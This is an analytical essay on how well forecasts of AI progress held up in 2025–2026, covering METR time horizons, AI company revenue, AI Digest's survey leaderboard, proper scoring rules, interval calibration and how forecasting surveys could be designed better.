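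By March Cotra thought this forecast was much too low. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she explained that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, which would require it to double roughly every three and a half months.

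She also wondered whether the measure would remain meaningful. A team can divide up a project that would take one person a year, but five people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any size, with some copies assigning work to others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well might take two months. If it works even partly, horizons measured by one person's working time could rise sharply without a matching rise in the model's ability.

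Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Nguyen and Fithian had found in October that multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not make it harder for AI by the same amount each time, which makes it even harder to compare 24 hours with 100. Cotra's first forecast was very probably too low, but whether her second was right may depend on which tasks METR uses.

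She forecast Epoch's index by adding 15 points, about a year's growth at the recent rate, to the score of 154. Her forecast has held up well and may turn out slightly low. At that rate, the index would rise from 167 in September to about 172 by the end of December, though it moves in jumps as companies release models.

Revenue had passed her median by late autumn. NDTV Profit puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion a month later. Anthropic counts some sales more generously than OpenAI does, but its figure would have to be about 35% too high for the true total to be only $110 billion. Applying the more generous method to both companies would raise the total. Reports in late September put OpenAI's figure at $70 billion, apparently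 including revenue that belonged to its partners.

Cotra described her median forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion, but it is a 3.6-fold increase. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. The latest figures imply about a 4.3-fold increase, so her median was too low, while the fivefold increase she said she had in mind looks slightly too high.

Forecasters who extended the newest trend did worse. In July, Wiblin thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for over $200 billion in revenue by the end of the year. Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a rate that would multiply it 116 times in a year if it lasted, though Wiblin warned that such rates were averages over very short periods. But between May and October it rose from $47 billion to $81 billion, a rate that would multiply it less than fourfold in a year. OpenAI's revenue didn't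 grow in October and November, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) had described its business as accelerating in the quarter before.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than a quarter. Some colleagues thought 10% was high in January, but after Opus 4.6 it again seemed about right to her. By November she had joined METR and read its findings on Anthropic, and she believed that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, which is still far short of full automation.

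### AI Digest's 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again for 2026. The AI Futures Project included questions about uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work, alongside those on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. This fills a gap in the 2025 survey, which Epoch AI had described as a way to track a view of the future in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities. None of that survey's eleven questions directly measured the speed of research.

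The survey closed on 25 January, about two weeks before Opus 4.6 came out. The respondents therefore had roughly the same information as Cotra when she made her first forecasts, and none could react to the model that changed her mind. No interim results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

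## How much one year's results can show about a forecaster

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 413 people on the leaderboard of AI Digest's 2025 survey. The survey had only eleven questions, so it is hard to tell whether her place reflects skill or luck. Anyone who entered both the 2025 and 2026 surveys will have two results to compare once AI Digest has resolved the second.

### How scoring rules work

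A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe. The Brier score, used earlier to grade the forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels, is one example for yes-or-no questions:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating either 90% or 50% instead would raise the expected score to 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes q and states p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest only when p equals q.

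Simpler scoring formulas can encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Suppose the score were just the distance between the forecast p and the outcome o, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

A forecast of a quantity such as revenue spreads probability over all the possible values. Its logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability density it gave to the value that occurred, so higher is better. Because the total probability is always 1, forecasters can raise the density at some values only by lowering it at others, and they expect to score highest by stating the densities they believe. If there are two possible outcomes, and a forecaster believes the first has probability q but states p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p =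 q. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts.

Suppose two people answered the survey's revenue question with a median of $16 billion, the same as the survey's. Each thinks the logarithm of revenue follows a bell curve, but one gives it a standard deviation (s) of 0.38 and the other 0.60. If x is the actual revenue in billions of dollars, and we drop the constants that are the same for both, the score is

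score = −ln s − (ln(x/16))² / (2s²)

| | Narrower forecast | Wider forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, s | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 80% credible interval | $9.8B to $26.0B | $7.4B to $34.5B |
| Score if revenue had been $16B | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Score at the actual $30.4B | −0.46 | −0.06 |

The wider forecast scored better on the actual result, but the narrower one would have scored better if revenue had been between about $10 billion and $25.6 billion.

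A single question is weak evidence of whose spread was right. Even if the wider forecast described the uncertainty perfectly, the narrower one would score better 57% of the time, because most results fall fairly close to the median. The wider forecast would still have the better average score, because its margin is larger when it does better. But its expected lead would reach twice the standard error only after about 50 unrelated questions of this kind. Small differences between probabilities take even more questions to detect. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, separating a forecaster who always says 70% from one who always says 60% takes about 340 questions by the same standard.

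### AI Digest's leaderboard

According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland chose the survey's scoring method, but neither the project's write-up nor Epoch AI's gives the formula. Epoch AI reports that the leaderboard scores run from about −6 to 2, so they can't be plain Brier scores, which are never negative. A long tail of very bad scores would fit a logarithmic rule that compares each person with the other respondents, but this is only a guess.

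The formula matters because all the questions were optional. Someone who skipped the revenue question avoided the survey's most striking miss, which may have improved their rank, depending on how Lifland treated missing answers.

Respondents' ranks also depended on when they answered. About a third of the people on the leaderboard made their forecasts before OpenAI announced o3. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of them, and came 41st overall but 8th among these early respondents. So only 7 of the 40 people above him had answered early, whereas about 13 would be expected if timing had made no difference. His colleague Jonas Vollmer, who answered after the announcement, came 10th, and only two early respondents finished above him. One was Cotra, whose third place is more impressive because she forecast before the announcement.

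Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts have the best expected score but not necessarily the best chance of winning. If everyone else honestly says 60%, someone who says 100% has a worse expected Brier score (0.40 against 0.24) but a 60% chance of beating them all on that question. AI Digest promised on its survey form to use random IDs for people who didn't want their names on the leaderboard, so they could make a reckless guess and claim credit if it succeeded, with little risk to their reputation if it failed. There is no sign that many people did this, but reckless guesses that turned out right would tend to be near the top of any leaderboard.

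### The survey's intervals

Respondents could also add an 80% credible interval to each numerical forecast. Over many questions, about 80% of these intervals should contain the result if the respondents were well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often things happened.

| Question | Usable intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
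| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

The seven shares average about 77%, close to 80%. That looks like good calibration, and with 906 intervals the measurement might seem precise.

All 111 revenue intervals were forecasts of the same number. If revenue had been $20 billion, many of the 47 that missed would probably have contained it, and the respondents would have looked better calibrated with the same forecasts. With hundreds of respondents, we can measure quite accurately how the group did on one outcome, but not how it would have done on a different one. If we treat each question, rather than each response, as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average share runs from about 67% to 87%, so the respondents may have been somewhat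 overconfident or somewhat underconfident.

An individual's record is even less informative. A perfectly calibrated person has only a 21% chance of getting all seven results inside their 80% intervals. An overconfident person whose 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time still has a 16% chance of getting at least six.

Only about 37% of the answers to these questions came with a usable interval, so the people who gave them may not be typical. It also isn't clear whether Epoch calculated the OSWorld share before or after the correction to that result. The corrected score is further from the median forecast, so it probably fell outside more of the intervals.

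Still, the respondents seem to have done much better than some other groups. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, analysed 90% intervals that readers of his website had given for AI in 2027 and 2030. For one question, the readers estimated what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. They could have given a range of 0% to 100%, which was certain to contain the answer, but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore show, years before the question resolved, that the readers were overconfident as a group.

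*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 16 earlier questions on the forecasting site and reports that only two results fell in the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, two or fewer would fall there about once in 500 tries. The two results that did were for questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which usually follows a steady trend.

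### How many separate tests there were

The survey's seven numerical questions don't amount to seven separate tests if the same surprise affects several of them. A better training method, for instance, could raise the scores on all five benchmarks and bring in more revenue. If each forecast error has variance v and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average error is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

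With m independent questions, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | 7 questions count as | 30 questions count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the survey was worth about two and a half independent questions, and adding 23 more of the same kind would barely have helped. No number of them could count as more than 1/r, or about 3.3. (These figures apply to whether forecasters expect too much or too little overall. For interval coverage, r should be the correlation between hits, which may be lower because a result can miss an interval on either side.)

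The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can estimate r from a single year with one error per question. Binksmith and colleagues plotted the correlations between responses to different questions, and most were positive. People who forecast a high score on one benchmark tended to forecast high scores on others. The plot doesn't show whether the errors would rise and fall together from year to year.

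Correlated forecasts and correlated errors can occur without each other. If an optimist forecasts ten points more than a pessimist on every benchmark, the forecasts for any two benchmarks are perfectly correlated across the two people, even if the benchmarks are unrelated. If everybody gave identical forecasts, there would be no variation between people to correlate, but one breakthrough could still make all the forecasts too low.

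Forecast errors on the five benchmarks may be correlated. Epoch notes that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, perhaps because all five depend on the same underlying capability. But the median forecasts in 2025 were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, which is hard to explain with a single surprise. Five errors are too few to conclude much from, though.

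### Short timelines against long timelines

Epoch also compared two groups of respondents on the benchmark questions. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 (median +0.023), while those who expected it later averaged +0.059 (median +0.088). The gap between the averages is tiny compared with the leaderboard's range of −6 to 2. A t-test gave p = 0.39, meaning that if the groups had no underlying difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

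The reported averages and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to +0.24 for the gap between the groups. This interval accounts only for chance in who answered the survey. The t-test treats respondents as independent, but they were all scored on the same five results. People with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores, so they would have done better relative to the other group if progress had been faster, and worse if it had been slower. Even a very small p-value would therefore have shown only that one group did better in 2025, not that it would do better in most years.

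The "short" and "long" groups also differed less than their names suggest. Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, had a median of around 2031, which would put him among the people with longer timelines. Very few of the dates were after 2040, so the comparison says little about views like Ege Erdil's.

A larger gap still wouldn't settle who is right about the 2030s, because people who agree about next year can disagree about the next decade. In the spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the superforecasters' 3.5. Yet the public didn't expect AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours until 2037, while the superforecasters expected it by 2028.

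Suppose the superforecasters and the public had each forecast a lognormal distribution around their 2026 median, with a spread of 0.4. A result of 6 hours, double the public's median, would be only 1.8 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the public's. That is a weak reason to prefer one group's long-range date over the other's when the dates are nine years apart.

The AI Futures Project remarked that the result would "naively" indicate that AI was on track for high-level machine intelligence in 2030, because the respondents were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date for it. The inference is naive because respondents with later dates were about equally right on benchmarks, so the same reasoning would also put AI on track for their dates.

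### Who enters, who reports and who grades

In a large enough group, some people will do well by chance. If 413 people flipped coins to predict whether each of five benchmark results would be above or below some value, about 13 would get all five right. A reader who later heard only from those 13 would think they were remarkably good forecasters.

Forecasters with good results have more reason to talk about them. This is less of a concern with Cotra, who shared her forecasts long before the results and was frank afterwards about missing on revenue. The AI Futures Project reported ranks for the staff members who had agreed to attach their names to their forecasts. There is no equally detailed account from someone who ranked 350th. Published scores are therefore likely to be higher on average than the scores of all forecasts, even if the published accounts are accurate.

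One good year can still be evidence of skill if it includes enough questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Earlier research found that they kept doing well for several years. That tournament had many more questions than AI Digest's survey, on a wider range of subjects. The skill doesn't necessarily carry over to AI, as the superforecasters showed when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold.

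Some questions also can't be scored. By June 2023, only 69 of the 111 questions on AI progress that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 had resolved unambiguously, although some of the rest weren't yet due. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament for forecasting bots, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, even though all were supposed to resolve within a few months.

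Losing one question in eleven at random wouldn't matter much, but whether a question is lost may depend on how fast AI improves. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her 80th percentile for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was that it would be too long for METR to measure accurately. If organisers discard a question whenever that happens, they discard it in the years when the forecasters who predicted the fastest progress were right. They could avoid this by deciding beforehand that "too long to measure" counts as a result above some stated number.

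A forecaster's score can depend as much on the grading as on the forecasts. Marcus and Habryka graded the same seven predictions about 2024 and reached very different totals. The AI 2027 team's pace multiplier also varied with the kind of average used. Lifland settled the survey's questions and had also published a scenario of his own, so he had a stake in whether the year looked fast. Keeping his name off the leaderboard removed only one incentive to grade in his own favour. The survey's written rules and numerical results did leave him less room for judgement than Marcus had, except on questions like the one about weapons risk.

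### A better set of questions

Organisers could most easily improve the survey by asking everyone for a range as well as a median, and by publishing the scoring formula before the survey opens. They could then score every respondent's uncertainty, not just that of the third or so who volunteered an interval. They could also publish the full distribution of scores, so that readers would have more than the winners' accounts. Checking the starting figures more carefully would have helped in 2025, when outdated numbers affected the revenue and Cybench questions.

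More coding and mathematics benchmarks would add little, because their results depend on the same models and so barely raise the effective number of questions. A better set would include more independent outcomes, such as chip deliveries, the share of firms that renew their AI subscriptions, or the result of a randomised trial like METR's. Organisers could also show draft questions to a few people with short timelines and a few with long ones, and keep those on which the groups disagree. A question on which everyone gives the same forecast can't show which group forecasts better, though it may be useful for checking calibration.

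Important questions are often hard to settle. *Long list of AI questions* separates questions that would suit a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, though it describes the boundary as fairly arbitrary. It suggests giving some of the difficult ones to a "resolution council", a group that would do the work of reaching a judgement. The State of AI Report's predictions for 2027 include both kinds. Anyone can check whether Visa or Mastercard has introduced a dispute rule about purchases made by AI agents. It is much harder to check whether an agent has halved its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, because somebody has to choose the tasks and measure the failures. A council with members from both sides would judge that better than the person who wrote the prediction.

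The 2026 survey already handles some of these problems better. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies one of its questions, with rules for what to do if METR changes its tasks, tests a model after the year ends or finds that a model has trained on the answers. Lifland again makes the final decision. The answer is a doubling time fitted to all the record-setting models of the previous twelve months, so a single fluke at the end of the year matters less than it would if the answer were the last value. The fit can still shift for reasons unrelated to progress in 2026. One trader pointed out that METR's revision had raised the late-2025 horizons, which would make growth in 2026 look slower.

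Organisers can get many more results by asking about shorter periods, but they may then measure a different skill. ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems forecast, puts a new system on its preliminary leaderboard only after at least 225 questions have resolved, which typically takes around ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable, since being good at predicting next week doesn't prove that a forecaster would have expected o3.

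For year-ahead forecasts, the best remedy is probably to ask the same people similar questions every year. *AI forecasting in 2026* combined four quarterly comparisons between professional forecasters and bots instead of relying on one. AI Digest could begin with the people who entered both of its surveys. If the 2025 ranks were pure luck, about one in ten of those who finished in the top tenth of this group should do so again in 2026. A much higher share would suggest that these forecasters have some lasting trait, though it might only be optimism if optimistic forecasts do well in both years.
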